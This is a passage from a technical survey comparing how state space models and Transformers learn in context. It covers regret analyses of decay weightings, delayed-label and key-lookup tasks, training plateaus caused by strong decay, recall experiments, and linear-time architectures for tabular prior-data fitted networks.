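θ̂_t = Σ_s κ_(t−s) x_s y_s

where the weight κ depends only on an example's age. Since θ never changes, no example goes out of date, and equal weights on the whole prompt look like the natural choice.

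Equal weights give poor early predictions. Suppose the prompt has 10,000 examples and each gets a weight of 1/10,000. By the end, the products average to roughly θ. After the first 100 examples, however, the weights add up to only 0.01, so the estimate is about 1% of θ and the predictions are close to zero. Larger weights would fix the early predictions, but their sum would soon exceed 1 and make the estimate too large unless the layer discounted old examples. This forgetting lets the layer give new examples a large weight from the start, but it makes the later average noisier.

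For a single input with variance 1, the trade-off has a simple form. Let λ be the variance of θ across prompts, σ² the variance of the label noise, and v = 2λ + σ² the variance of a product x_s y_s around θ. An SSM with decay α gives an example of age u the weight (1 − α)α^u. This average is as noisy as an equal average of W = (1 + α)/(1 − α) examples. To leading order, the squared errors over the whole prompt add up to

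λW/4 + vT/W

The first term comes from the slow start and the second from noise. Linear attention with a context of L tokens weights its examples equally, which gives

λL/3 + vT/L

At the same noise level, the exponential average starts up faster, with a factor of 1/4 instead of 1/3. The best W gives regret √(λvT), and the best L gives 2/√3 times that, about 15% more. Arda and colleagues prove that no other weighting by age beats the exponential to leading order.

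The table works this out for λ = σ² = 1 and T = 10,000, again to leading order.

| Weights on past examples | Regret | At T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always answer 0) | T | 10,000 |
| Equal over the whole prompt, best size | T/4 | 2,500 |
| Equal over the last 300 examples | 2√T | 200 |
| Exponential, α = 0.994 | √(3T) | 173 |
| 1/t on every example at step t | 2 ln T | 18 |

With several inputs, the SSM can give each direction of θ its own decay, while attention has one context length for all of them. Let λ_i be the variance of θ in direction i, for uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, and let v_i = λ_i + Σ_j λ_j + σ². The SSM's regret is then ζ√T and attention's is (2/√3)ζ̄√T, with

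ζ = Σ_i √(λ_i v_i)

ζ̄ = √(Σ_i λ_i × Σ_i v_i)

The two constants are equal if θ varies equally in all directions. If nearly all its variation lay in one of ten directions, and the noise variance equalled the total variance of θ, attention's regret would be about three times the SSM's. Both results require a total width of at least p. A narrower layer misses a direction of θ, so its regret is proportional to T.

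This is consistent with the earlier result that equal weights are optimal for independent examples, because that result concerned only the error after the last example. The advantage of exponential weights also depends on a restriction that real models don't have. A layer that divides its sum by the number of examples so far can use the weight 1/t, which reduces the regret to the value in the last row of the table. Softmax attention with equal scores does this automatically, and some recurrent layers have a similar normalisation. Adding a second layer that corrects for Σ x_s x_sᵀ stops the regret from growing, for both attention and SSMs. In the SSM version, the state holds both sums that make up the sufficient statistic for regression.

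### Which weights trained models learn first

Arda and colleagues tested whether complete models are still biased towards these weightings. They trained one-layer Transformers and Mamba-2 models to estimate a hidden number from 128 noisy measurements. In one task the number stayed fixed, so the correct estimate weighted all measurements equally. In the other it drifted, and the optimal estimate was 0.9 times the previous estimate plus 0.1 times the new measurement. The drifting task is a simple case of the linear-Gaussian processes that Zhang and Xing study, with a Kalman gain that is constant from the first step.

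| Task | Transformer, relative error | Mamba-2, relative error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, equal weights right | 0.0032 | 0.0061 | Mamba-2 1.9 times higher |
| Drifting number, exponential weights right | 0.0796 | 0.0186 | Transformer 4.3 times higher |

The errors are averages over 20 training runs, relative to the size of the optimal estimates. The Transformer had the lower error in 19 of the 20 runs when the number was fixed, and Mamba-2 had the lower error in all 20 when it drifted. Weights fitted to the models' predictions were flatter for the Transformer and decayed exponentially for Mamba-2, whichever task the models had trained on.

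Both models can represent either solution. When Arda and colleagues gave each model initial values that favoured its less natural solution, Mamba-2's error on the fixed number fell by 60%, to below that of the ordinary Transformer. The Transformer's error on the drifting number fell by 71%, but was still about a quarter above Mamba-2's. In two runs of 1,800 updates instead of 450, the Transformer learned the exponential weights without special initial values, though Mamba-2 still trailed on the fixed number. The factors of 1.9 and 4.3 therefore measure how readily each architecture learns a weighting in a short training run.

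### A label that arrives after a fixed delay

In the next problem, each label arrives K steps after its input. With K = 2, the label at step 5 belongs to x_3 and the label at step 6 to x_4. A convolution over three tokens covers steps 3 to 5 and brings x_3, x_4 and y_5 together. The SSM layer can then write the product x_3 y_5 to its state and read the state with x_4. In general, the convolution has to span K + 1 tokens, much as it had to span a context and the symbol after it in the Markov chains of Bondaschi and colleagues.

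If the convolution is shorter, a single SSM layer with a fixed decay has regret proportional to T, however large its state. A single layer of linear attention also fails, whatever its width and context length. Although it has access to all the tokens, each term of its output combines only the current token and one earlier token. To use an old example, it would have to combine the label from one token, the input from another, and the input for the next prediction from a third. Two attention layers succeed, with the first copying inputs forward as in an induction head.

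Once they can pair each input with its label, both architectures reach regret of order √T, provided K is at most of that order, but they need different amounts of memory. Attention can learn only from the labels it can attend to. With L labels, even the best estimate has a squared error of about pσ²/L, so the total excess over T steps is about pσ²T/L. Keeping this total to order √T requires L to grow at least like √T, for any fixed number of layers and with or without softmax. The SSM needs only p numbers for its estimate and K past tokens for its convolution, and neither depends on T. It therefore uses less memory on long prompts with short delays, but this advantage disappears when K is as large as √T.

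To test this on complete models, Arda and colleagues used prompts that record 600 pulls of 30 slot-machine arms. Each arm has a hidden coefficient that affects its rewards. Each reward appears 16 steps after its pull, without the arm's name. The model predicts the reward of the current pull. A score of 0 means it does no better than always giving a probability of ½, and 1 means it matches the Bayes prediction.

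One-layer Transformers scored below 0.01. A two-layer Transformer of width 16 scored close to 0 with a context of 16 tokens, 0.200 with 17 and 0.895 with 256. Mamba-2 stayed near 0 with a convolution of 16 tokens and improved at 17, where its score depended mainly on the size of its state. Among the models that reached 0.8, these used the least memory:

| Numbers stored | Two-layer Transformer | One-layer Mamba-2 |
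|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 9,313 | 3,837 |
| Key-value cache | 16,384 | none |
| Recurrent state | none | 256 |
| Convolution inputs | none | 816 |
| Total | 25,697 | 4,909 |

The Transformer needs 5.2 times as much in total, and 15 times as much excluding parameters. On a second version of the task, with simpler rewards, the total ratio was 2.2. These ratios are rough because both models come from a coarse grid of sizes, and each grid entry is the best of at least 20 training runs. Both architectures also started from weights that already pointed to the delay of 16.

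With Mamba's usual convolution window of four tokens, one layer could bridge a delay of at most three tokens. Stacking layers can in principle extend this reach. On a simpler regression with K = 4, a stack of two simplified SSM layers with three-token convolutions reached scores between 0.95 and 0.99, but at most 4 of 20 runs per setting reached 0.8. In the slot-machine experiment, a second Mamba-2 layer did not make up for a convolution that was one token too short.

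### A key that names the input

With a fixed delay, a model that can pair labels with inputs can also find the input for the next prediction, because both inputs are the same distance away. This no longer holds when every token carries a key and a label belongs to the last input with the same key. Suppose there are three keys, θ = 2 and no noise.

| Step | Key | Input | Label | The label belongs to |
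|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | none | |
| 2 | b | 3 | none | |
| 3 | c | −2 | none | |
| 4 | b | 4 | 6 | step 2 |
| 5 | a | −1 | 2 | step 1 |
| 6 | c | 2 | −4 | step 3 |

The delays are 2, 4 and 3, so the right input is not at a fixed position in the window. The keys come in a new random order every cycle, and the model sees the next key just before it predicts the next label.

Imprecise lookups have little effect on the estimate of θ, but they directly affect the prediction. If the vectors for a and c have a dot product of 0.3, a linear lookup for a returns 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.4 instead of 1. When estimating θ, such errors largely average out over many cycles, because the wrong inputs are unrelated to the labels. In the prediction at step 5, however, the same lookup gives 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 instead of 2. More examples improve the estimate of θ but don't correct this error.

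Arda and colleagues consider R key vectors, each with on the order of log R entries, whose pairwise dot products stay below ⅓. They prove that linear attention with any fixed number of layers has regret proportional to T, regardless of width and context length. After D layers, its output is a polynomial of degree at most 3^D in the entries of the next key. When R is large, this polynomial has far fewer coefficients than there are keys, so it can't return an independent input for each key. The same argument applies to SSMs whose decay is fixed or a linear function of the input.

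Softmax attention avoids this limitation because the exponential magnifies small differences between scores. If the layer multiplies the dot products by 15, a matching key, with a dot product of 1, outweighs a key with a dot product of ⅓ by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Two layers with two heads each are therefore enough for regret of order √T if each head is as wide as the longer of a key and an input. The width then needs to grow only like log R.

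An SSM whose decay passes through a sigmoid can also make sharp distinctions, but it has to store the candidates separately. The construction of Arda and colleagues gives every key two slots in the state for each input entry. At step t, the layer clears both slots of the current key and then adds x_t − x_(t+1) to every slot. The differences telescope, so each slot holds the latest input for its key, minus x_(t+1). In the second set of slots, the layer also clears the next key's slot before adding the difference, so the two sets differ only at that key. After step 4 in the example, the slots for a hold 1 − (−1) = 2 and 4 − (−1) = 5. Subtracting the second from the first and adding the current input gives 2 − 5 + 4 = 1, the input the model needs.

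Over two layers, this takes 4pR numbers. Arda and colleagues prove that at least on the order of R/log R numbers are necessary, so the construction is close to the best possible. Unlike the recall bounds in the previous section, which count bits, this bound holds even if each number has unlimited precision. But it applies only when just the first layer has an input-dependent decay, so it does not cover Mamba-2, where every layer has one.

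### Content lookup in complete models

In the experiments, the slot-machine task had 10 arms and 256 steps, and it used keys instead of a fixed delay to link rewards to pulls. With 32 keys, softmax Transformers scored at least 0.8 in 9 of 35 combinations of width and context length. Transformers without softmax did so in none, and Mamba-2 did so in 8 of 24 settings.

The Mamba-2 result does not depend on selective decay, since a version with input-independent decay succeeded in the same 8 settings. The model failed only when Arda and colleagues also removed the nonlinear functions that shape what it writes to the state. Those functions are a second way to distinguish sharply between keys. As in the regression and parity experiments, other parts of the Mamba block can thus do what selection does in the theory.

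The failure of linear attention is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain it at this size. With two layers and keys of 11 numbers, the polynomial may have up to 167,960 coefficients, far more than 32. The limit takes effect only for much larger sets of keys.

Arda and colleagues then varied the number of keys from 8 to 128 and recorded the smallest model that reached 0.8. The last two columns give the total memory of both layers, counting the cache for the full 256 tokens.

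| Keys | Transformer width | Mamba-2 state per layer | Transformer cache | Mamba-2 state, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 64 | 16,384 | 128 |
| 16 | 10 | 256 | 10,240 | 512 |
| 32 | 12 | 1,024 | 12,288 | 2,048 |
| 64 | 12 | 4,096 | 12,288 | 8,192 |
| 128 | 24 | none up to 16,384 | 24,576 | none up to 32,768 |

Each time the number of keys doubles, Mamba-2's state quadruples, while the Transformer's width hardly changes. Mamba-2's state grows faster than the theory requires, since the construction for the simplified layers grows only in proportion to R.

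The exponential gap between log R and R is in width, not total memory. The Transformer's cache also has to grow with the number of keys, because the right input can lie up to 2R − 1 steps back. Wherever Mamba-2 succeeded, its state was smaller than the Transformer's cache. At 32 keys, this holds even when the Transformer's context is cut to 63 tokens, where the Transformer still scored 0.808 with a cache of 3,024 numbers. Attention's advantage is that its layers can stay narrow, which limits the number of parameters and the computation per token.

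Before training the models on rewards, Arda and colleagues trained them to match each reward to its arm and key, with a longer matching phase for Mamba-2 than for the Transformer. The results show what the architectures can do after this extra training, which may be more than they would learn from rewards alone.

Even with help, training seems to have limited Mamba-2 at 128 keys. Its best score was 0.283 with a state of 8,192 numbers per layer and 0.186 with 16,384, even though the larger state could reproduce the smaller one by leaving half its numbers unused. On the version with simpler rewards, Mamba-2 reached 0.8 at 128 keys with 8,192 numbers per layer.

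## When the state is large enough but training does not use it

Mamba-2 scored lower on the slot-machine task even with a larger state, which suggests a problem with training. Wrong labels alone don't show whether a model's state is full or the model hasn't learned to use it, but a larger state helps only if the old one was full.

In *On the Importance of Gating* (September 2026), Tong, Lotfi and colleagues explain how decay can cause the training problem. Training data often let a model guess an answer without using the prompt, and strong decay makes guessing much easier to learn than using the prompt.

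### A task that memorising almost solves

The task has P fixed input vectors, each with a usual label of +1 or −1. Every prompt lists some of these vectors with their labels, but each label is flipped with probability ε. The query repeats one of the listed vectors, and the right answer is the label it has in that prompt. A model that memorises the usual labels in its weights is right with probability 1 − ε, or 90% of the time for ε = 0.1. To get the other 10% right as well, a model has to use the labels in the prompt.

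The model is one layer of linear attention with a single trainable decay. Its output weights on the input entries can memorise labels, while its output weight v on the label entry passes on the label stored in the state. All output weights start at zero. By the time the query arrives, decay has multiplied the matching example by α, which is small if the decay is strong or the example is far back.

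This factor slows down reading twice. The stored label is only α times its original size, so each training step raises v in proportion to α. The prediction then multiplies v by α again, so the contribution of reading grows like α². Memorising hardly depends on α, because the query itself contains the input vector. But only one query in P trains the memorised label of a given vector, while every query trains v. Flipped labels also undo part of the memorising, which leaves a fraction 1 − 2ε of the progress. At the start of training, reading therefore grows faster than memorising by a factor of

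Pα² / ((1 − 2ε)(1 + α)²)

For small α, the two are equal at α* ≈ √((1 − 2ε)/P). With P = 32 and ε = 0.1, α* is √(0.8/32) ≈ 0.16, or 0.19 without the approximation. If the matching example is four tokens back, reading has the advantage if the state retains at least 63% of its contents at each token. If the example is 100 tokens back, the state has to retain about 98% at each token. Single-layer models trained on the task behaved as the formula predicts.

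Below the threshold, the model memorises first and then stays on a plateau at about 90% accuracy. It can still escape, because the flipped labels keep causing errors that only reading can remove. Tong and colleagues use simplified equations to show that escape takes time of order 1/(α log(1/α)), where α is the initial value. If 90% of the state remains after each token, then by this formula escape takes about 260 times longer for a match 88 tokens back than for one 22 tokens back. Training could shorten the plateau by weakening the decay, but the gradient for the decay contains the factor (α log α)², which is tiny when α is close to 0.

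### Why long prompts need some decay

Weak decay causes a different problem in long prompts. To isolate it, Tong and colleagues use random labels, which a model can't memorise, and random input vectors with d entries. Because these vectors overlap slightly, every other example in the state adds some noise to the answer. Without decay, a prompt of ℓ examples gives an error rate of about

Φ(−√(d/(ℓ − 1)))

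where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. As the prompt grows, the error rate approaches ½, which is chance.

With decay, the noise stops growing as the prompt gets longer. Its total depends instead on τ, the number of tokens it takes for an example's weight to fall to 37% (1/e). However, the matching example decays too, so the model can recall it only if it is within roughly the last τ log(d/τ) tokens. The table applies these formulas to a prompt of 1,024 examples with d = 128. With τ = 16, each new token shrinks the existing state to 94% of its previous size.

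| Distance of the match from the query | Error without decay | Error with τ = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 36% | below 0.1% |
| 16 tokens | 36% | 6% |
| 32 tokens | 36% | 29% |
| 64 tokens | 36% | 47% |

Decay helps if the match is within about 39 tokens of the query and hurts if it is farther back.

### Recall, logical rules and tool calls

Tong and colleagues then tested full Mamba-2 models on a recall task, using a fixed dictionary of 10,000 pairs of keys and values, each eight tokens long. For each prompt, they took up to 512 of these pairs and changed each value token with probability 0.1. The prompt listed the altered pairs, then asked for the values of the first tenth of the keys. A model that answers from a memorised dictionary gets a whole value right 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time.

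A 24-layer model with the standard initialisation never got past this plateau in 100,000 training steps. With a weak enough initial decay, the same architecture reached near-perfect accuracy, and the weaker the decay, the sooner it did so. Capacity can't explain the difference, because the values in a full prompt contain 24,576 bits and the recurrent state can hold about 3,000 times as many at 16 bits per number. The standard model might have got past the plateau with another learning rate, since all the reported runs used the same one.

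Strong decay did better when the questions were about the last tenth of the keys and the prompts grew to as many as 2,048 pairs. In those prompts, the relevant pairs were close to the query and most of the others were distractors.

The logical-rule task works similarly. Each rule says "if A, then B" and has a four-digit name, and the model has to name a rule that leads from a starting statement towards a goal. Most names stayed the same throughout training, so the model could memorise them. Tong and colleagues tested for memorising by leaving the right rule out of the prompt, and for reading the prompt by including the rule under a new name. Four-layer models with stronger decay answered from memory for longer and learned to read the prompt later. Those with very weak decay never fully memorised the names.

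In a second version, every prompt used new names. The models trained on at most eight rules at a time and were then tested on up to 128, with the most relevant rules nearest the query. Models with strong decay remained accurate far beyond eight rules, while those with weak decay got worse. The initial decay largely determined the final one. Over 200,000 training steps, the median τ moved from 297 to 315 tokens in one model and from 17 to 14 in another.

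In the last experiment, Tong and colleagues rescaled the decay rates of a pretrained Mamba-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned the model to call software tools listed in the prompt, and tested it on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. They counted a hallucination whenever the model wrote a well-formed call to a function not on the list. Models with weaker decay hallucinated less and were moderately more accurate, even when their decay was weaker than in the original pretrained model.

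The prompt listed the most relevant tool first, farthest from the answer, which favours weak decay. Rescaling also changes how much of the tool list the state retains at test time, so the improvement may not come from better training alone. Unlike in the synthetic tasks, stronger decay did not help with longer lists. All the Mamba models handled the longer lists better than a Transformer with 2 billion parameters.

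### Training texts too short to teach forgetting

Pretraining can also leave a model with too little decay. In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested Mamba-2 models on finding a five-digit passkey in a long text. All but the smallest model were nearly perfect up to 8,000 tokens, the length of their training texts. Beyond 16,000 tokens they did poorly or failed completely, even when the passkey was near the end, because they had kept too much of the earlier text and it interfered with the passkey. If the state had simply faded, the models would still have found a passkey near the end.

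In one layer of the 370-million-parameter model, three of the eight heads examined still held the first token at more than 99.7% of its original strength after 8,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues made the model forget more without retraining it. They multiplied every decay by 0.9999, which shrinks a token's strength to 45% after 8,000 steps, and reduced the amount each token added to the state by a quarter. This lowered prediction error on long texts but raised it on short ones.

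Their explanation is that 8,000 tokens are too few to overload such a large state, so the model never has to learn to forget. When they trained a model from scratch on 512-token texts, its recall within that length improved as training continued, but its recall on longer texts got worse. The length that training texts had to be for a model to learn to forget grew linearly with the size of its state. For the 370-million-parameter model, the fitted line gives about 62,000 tokens, nearly eight times the original 8,000.

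After further training on longer texts, this model found passkeys almost perfectly in texts of 256,000 tokens, with the same architecture and state size. But the filler around the passkey was repetitive, so the result doesn't show that the model could recall arbitrary facts from a text of that length.

### Knowing which example to keep

*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) found that pretrained Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters do badly at looking up entries in a phone book, even when the question comes first. Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

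The failure comes from the step size, which controls how strongly each token is written to the state. Yarden and colleagues ran the model on the unmarked phone book but replaced the step sizes at the ten digits of the right number with those from the marked version. This change alone raised accuracy almost to the marked level. Increasing these step sizes by a constant factor made accuracy almost perfect, and reducing them brought it close to zero.

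Each layer computes its step size from the current token's representation, so the step size can reflect the token's importance only if the representation already does. Without the marker, this information took nearly ten layers to become fully readable in the representation, and longer to show up in the step sizes. The state had enough room, but the information about what to store arrived after some of the layers that matter most for storing the number. Yarden and colleagues leave open whether training or the architecture is responsible, since a gate computed only from the current token's representation may always need several layers to reflect an earlier request.

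In *When Less Memory Helps*, Park and Yang (2026) tested pretrained models with prompts that named a person, listed short biographies, and then asked about that person. Only RWKV-7 reliably benefited from seeing the name first, and mostly by matching the name's text. Telling the largest RWKV-7 model to remember the person raised recall by 46 percentage points, but telling it to ignore the person still raised recall by 35 points.

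After fine-tuning on 12,000 such prompts, one RWKV-7 model's recall from 256 biographies rose from 8% to 97% with the same state size. Gated DeltaNet also learned to use the name, while two older designs, gated linear attention and RetNet, gained little. The architecture therefore affects how easily a model learns what to keep. Park and Yang did not measure what the fine-tuned models wrote to their states, so the improvement could also come from reading the state better.

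### When a smaller memory improves what a model learns

The same study also found tasks on which limited memory was an advantage. Park and Yang gave small models some of the pixels of a handwritten digit, in random order, along with each pixel's position. During training, they asked only about pixels the model had already seen, so a model could answer perfectly by copying. They then tested the models on the missing pixels. A model that always answered "background" would score 0.50.

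| Model | Memory | Pixels shown | Missing pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-7 | 9,216 numbers | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Transformer | up to 3.2 million numbers | 1.00 | 0.50 |

RWKV-7 had learned to fill in the rest of the digit, while the Transformer had learned only to copy. When RWKV-7 received pixels from a different digit with a similar amount of ink, its score on the missing pixels fell to 0.64, so it was using the prompt and not just filling in an average digit.

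Park and Yang attribute the difference to pressure to compress. But a digit's 784 black-or-white pixels would fit in 49 numbers of 16 bits, so a shortage of bits did not create that pressure. If memory is the cause, it must be because the update rule makes exact storage hard to achieve or to learn. RWKV-7 and the Transformer also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show that memory size is responsible.

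A second experiment varied the size of the state within one architecture and found that a smaller state helped only when the task still required the whole letter. The models read 192 of the 576 cells of a blurred letter, after a cue that gave the approximate position of the cell they would be asked about. With a vague cue, RWKV-7 reconstructed the unseen cells best when its state was smallest, at 256 numbers, with an error of 0.59 compared with 0.65 for interpolating between the nearest readings. With a precise cue in training, the same small state had an error of 1.65, because the model only needed to store the cells near the cued position.

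Transformers gave a similar result when Park and Yang limited their caches. The error was 0.73 with a 288-token cache and 1.63 with the full cache. In another test, three hidden numbers determined the values of 128 keys. Transformers trained with a short attention window predicted unseen values better than those trained with a full cache, in all five pairs of runs at every window size. Adding the window only after training made predictions worse, so the benefit came from learning under the limit. When the values were pure noise, predictions of unseen values stayed at chance.

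All of these tests used small models and artificial data, and in some, each architecture was trained only once. Park and Yang did not show a benefit on practical tasks. On digit classification with few labels, RWKV-7 beat the Transformer but did worse than an autoencoder that saw the pixels laid out as an image.

### Changing the training but not the architecture

The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to keep the architecture and state size fixed and change the model's initialization or training. If the model then succeeds, the state could hold the information all along.

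The learning rate can determine whether a model learns to use its state. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto ran more than 3,000 experiments, mainly on associative recall and copying. Attention worked over a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most rates and almost perfectly in a narrow range. The original recall tests by Arora and colleagues used a grid of learning rates coarse enough to miss that range. With a finer grid, two-layer Mamba models solved recall on sequences much longer than their width. Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that optimisation, not expressive power, is the main difference from Transformers. This is too strong as a general claim, because the capacity bounds still hold and narrow Hyena models remained well behind attention after tuning.

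Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, changed only the starting weights. They had noticed that Mamba layers which failed to copy looked only at recent tokens, while a single attention layer in the same place looked back over the whole string. They therefore started the SSM layers close to linear attention. In Mamba-2, their method, called mimetic initialisation, has three main parts:

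- The decay starts close to 1, so the state keeps early tokens.
- The read and write weights start out similar, so a token's read vector tends to match what similar tokens wrote.
- The short convolution starts by passing each token through unchanged.

In the original Mamba, only the change to the decay had a large effect, but in Mamba-2 the three changes worked best together. A two-layer Mamba-2 model struggled to learn to copy strings of 1,000 tokens with the default initialisation, but learned to copy strings of about 4,000 with the new one. On associative recall, the limit rose from about 900 tokens to at least 1,800. The copied strings were random, so the model could not have memorised them in its weights. Strong initial decay can therefore hold back learning even without the shortcut that Tong and colleagues study.

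Trockman and colleagues tried only three learning rates, so some of the default model's failures may come from the narrow range of learning rates that Okpekpe and Orvieto found, which would still be a training problem. Pretraining had much the same effect as the new initialisation. A pretrained Mamba model learned to copy well after fine-tuning, and some layers of a pretrained model already had a decay near 1 and similar read and write weights.

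If a model still fails after such changes, its state may be full, but another training method might still work. The evidence for a full state is stronger when better training stops helping but a larger state does help. Park and Yang found this pattern in RWKV-7 models trained from scratch on random pairs, without the relevant key being named in advance. Recall fell along the same curve whether the longest training list had 128 pairs or 1,024, and a larger state moved the drop to longer lists. In the copying experiments, a larger state barely increased the length of the strings that the default Mamba-2 model could copy. With mimetic initialisation, a state dimension of 32 did about as well as 512 had without it, and increasing the dimension further let the model copy longer strings.

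## Tabular data and reinforcement learning: contexts of thousands of examples

A training table can have a million labelled rows, and an agent that learns by trial and error may take thousands of steps to work out a task. At these lengths a Transformer's cache takes up a lot of memory, so a fixed-size state is a natural candidate for both uses.

### A whole table as the prompt

Analysts usually fit a new model to every table, most often an ensemble of decision trees such as XGBoost or CatBoost. A prior-data fitted network uses in-context learning instead. Its designers write a random procedure, the prior, that generates synthetic tables, and they train the network to predict held-out labels in a very large number of them. Given a real table, the network reads all the labelled rows as its prompt and predicts the labels of new rows in one pass. *TabPFN* (2022) describes this as approximate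 Bayesian prediction. If φ is a possible mechanism behind the table D, the network approximates

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

TabPFN's prior draws these mechanisms from random neural networks and from causal models, in which some columns influence others. This follows the same principle as the synthetic regression experiments but covers a much wider range of functions.

TabPFN is a Transformer that treats each row as one token. Labelled rows attend to each other, and new rows attend only to labelled ones. The model has no position encoding, so attention's sum over rows is the same in any order, and shuffling the rows doesn't change the predictions. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists three successors, TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, as insensitive to row order by design, though the first two depend on column order.

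The original TabPFN handles about 1,000 rows. A 12-layer Transformer of width 512 caches 12,288 numbers per row, so a million rows take about 25 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. Linear attention with the same depth and width and four heads keeps a state of about 786,000 numbers for a table of any length, which is the size of the Transformer's cache for 64 rows. Computation time is an even bigger problem for the Transformer, because a million rows require a trillion comparisons per head in every layer.

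### How row order enters a recurrence

Decay gives more weight to the last rows in a table, but even without decay, row order matters once a model has two layers. Suppose the first layer outputs a running total of the values it reads, and the second adds up those outputs. If the rows contain 1 and then 2, the first layer outputs 1 and 3, and the second ends at 4. If the rows are reversed, the first layer outputs 2 and 3, and the second ends at 5. The first layer's final state is 3 both times, but its earlier output depends on which row came first.

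This happens in any causal model, where each token can use only earlier tokens. Non-causal linear attention avoids it by summing over all labelled rows before any row uses the result. However, the model then can't process the table as a stream. A new labelled row changes the first layer's sum, and therefore every row's input to the second layer, so the model has to process the whole table again.

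To test how much this matters, Zeng, Dinh and colleagues (2025), in *TabFlex*, retrained TabPFN with causal attention and compared it with the original on synthetic tables of increasing length. The original model's accuracy kept rising, while the causal version's soon levelled off and then fell. Replacing the Transformer layers with Mamba-2 gave a higher training loss and a much lower average AUC on 150 datasets. (AUC measures how well a classifier ranks cases, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.) The Mamba result may be partly due to training, because Zeng and colleagues reused TabPFN's training recipe, and a later study found that the recipe's batch size and schedule made SSMs forget what they had learned.

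Zeng and colleagues therefore built TabFlex with non-causal linear attention. On 57 small datasets, TabFlex had a median normalised AUC of 0.96 and took 0.29 seconds per 1,000 rows, compared with 0.97 and 0.82 seconds for TabPFN. The next table shows AUC on large datasets, where TabFlex used all the training rows and TabPFN used only 3,000. The last column gives the fifth-best result among the other methods.

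| Dataset | Rows | TabPFN | TabFlex | TabFlex time (s) | Fifth-best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs | 98,050 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 4.9 | 0.79 |
| MiniBooNE | 130,064 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 7.2 | 0.98 |
| Albert | 425,240 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 13.5 | 0.71 |
| Airlines | 539,383 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 4.2 | 0.70 |
| Poker-hand | 1,025,009 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 4.9 | 0.54 |

The extra rows helped greatly on poker-hand but little on most of the other datasets. TabFlex's main gain is speed, and at least five other methods beat it on the first four datasets. The version of TabFlex for large tables was also trained on prompts of 50,000 rows, so linear attention alone doesn't explain the poker-hand result.

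### Reading in both directions and averaging over orders

Koch, Wever and colleagues (2025), in *State-Space Models for Tabular Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, kept the SSM and tried to reduce its dependence on order. They replaced TabPFN's Transformer with Mamba or with Hydra, a variant of Mamba that reads the sequence in both directions. In Hydra, every row can use information from every other row, but how strongly one row influences another still depends on their positions.

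On 30 datasets with up to 2,000 rows each, Hydra's accuracy was on average 3.6% higher than Mamba's and within about 1.1% of the Transformer's. But Hydra trained for 134 hours, compared with 52 for Mamba and 48 for the Transformer, so reading in a second direction may not explain all of its lead over Mamba.

The other remedy was to shuffle the labelled rows several times, make a prediction for each order and average the results. An average over all possible orders would not depend on the original order. Averaging over a few random orders brought predictions from different shuffles closer together and raised accuracy slightly. Prediction time grows in proportion to the number of shuffles, which uses up some of the time the SSM saves.

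Hydra processed up to 131,072 rows on an 80-gigabyte GPU, four times the Transformer's maximum of 32,768. Koch and colleagues incorrectly call this a gain of two orders of magnitude. The Transformer ran out of memory because it stored the full matrix of comparisons between rows, which newer implementations of attention avoid. The test used random numbers as input, so it did not measure accuracy on tables of that size.

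### Tables longer than those in training

*Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2026) compared the layers in models that all had 12.5 million parameters and trained on the same synthetic tables of at most 1,000 rows. The table gives average AUC on the benchmarks OpenML-CC18, which stays within 1,000 rows, and TabArena, which includes longer tables.

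| Model | OpenML-CC18 | TabArena |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention, non-causal | 0.8900 | 0.8172 |
| DeltaNet with both changes described below | 0.8884 | 0.8139 |
| DeltaNet | 0.8860 | 0.8074 |
| Linear attention, non-causal | 0.8833 | 0.8004 |
| Linear attention, causal | 0.8817 | 0.8033 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.8784 | 0.7912 |
| CatBoost, fitted to each table | 0.8833 | 0.8231 |

DeltaNet's state depends on row order, yet it did better than linear attention that ignores order. At these lengths, correcting the prediction error when writing to the state helps more than ignoring row order.

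The recurrent models began to get worse when tables were two to four times longer than those in training. DeltaNet's performance fell sharply, and reading in both directions didn't prevent the decline. To find out whether the state was too small, Schnurr and colleagues froze a trained DeltaNet and used gradient descent to search for a state that fitted a table of 128,000 rows. With that state, the model did better than softmax attention. The state is therefore large enough to hold a good summary of the table, but DeltaNet's own updates don't produce one.

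One cause of the decline was the write rate β_t, which sets how far each row moves the state. Later layers can infer roughly how many rows have passed, and DeltaNet had learned to lower its write rate as that number grew. But beyond 1,000 rows the rate stayed too high, so new rows kept changing an estimate that should have settled. Schnurr and colleagues multiplied β_t by 256/(t + 256), which is 0.20 at row 1,000 and 0.002 at row 128,000. This largely stopped the decline. Their other change lets every row read from the final state instead of the state at its own position, so each row has access to the whole table in a single pass per layer. With both changes, DeltaNet came within 0.004 of softmax attention on both benchmarks.

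### Tabular models in late 2026

The best tabular models still use softmax attention. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists row limits of 10,000 for TabPFNv2 and 50,000 for TabPFN-2.5, and *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports handling tables of up to a million rows with 200 columns. TabPFN-3 compresses each row before applying attention across rows, but the compute for that attention still grows with the square of the number of rows.

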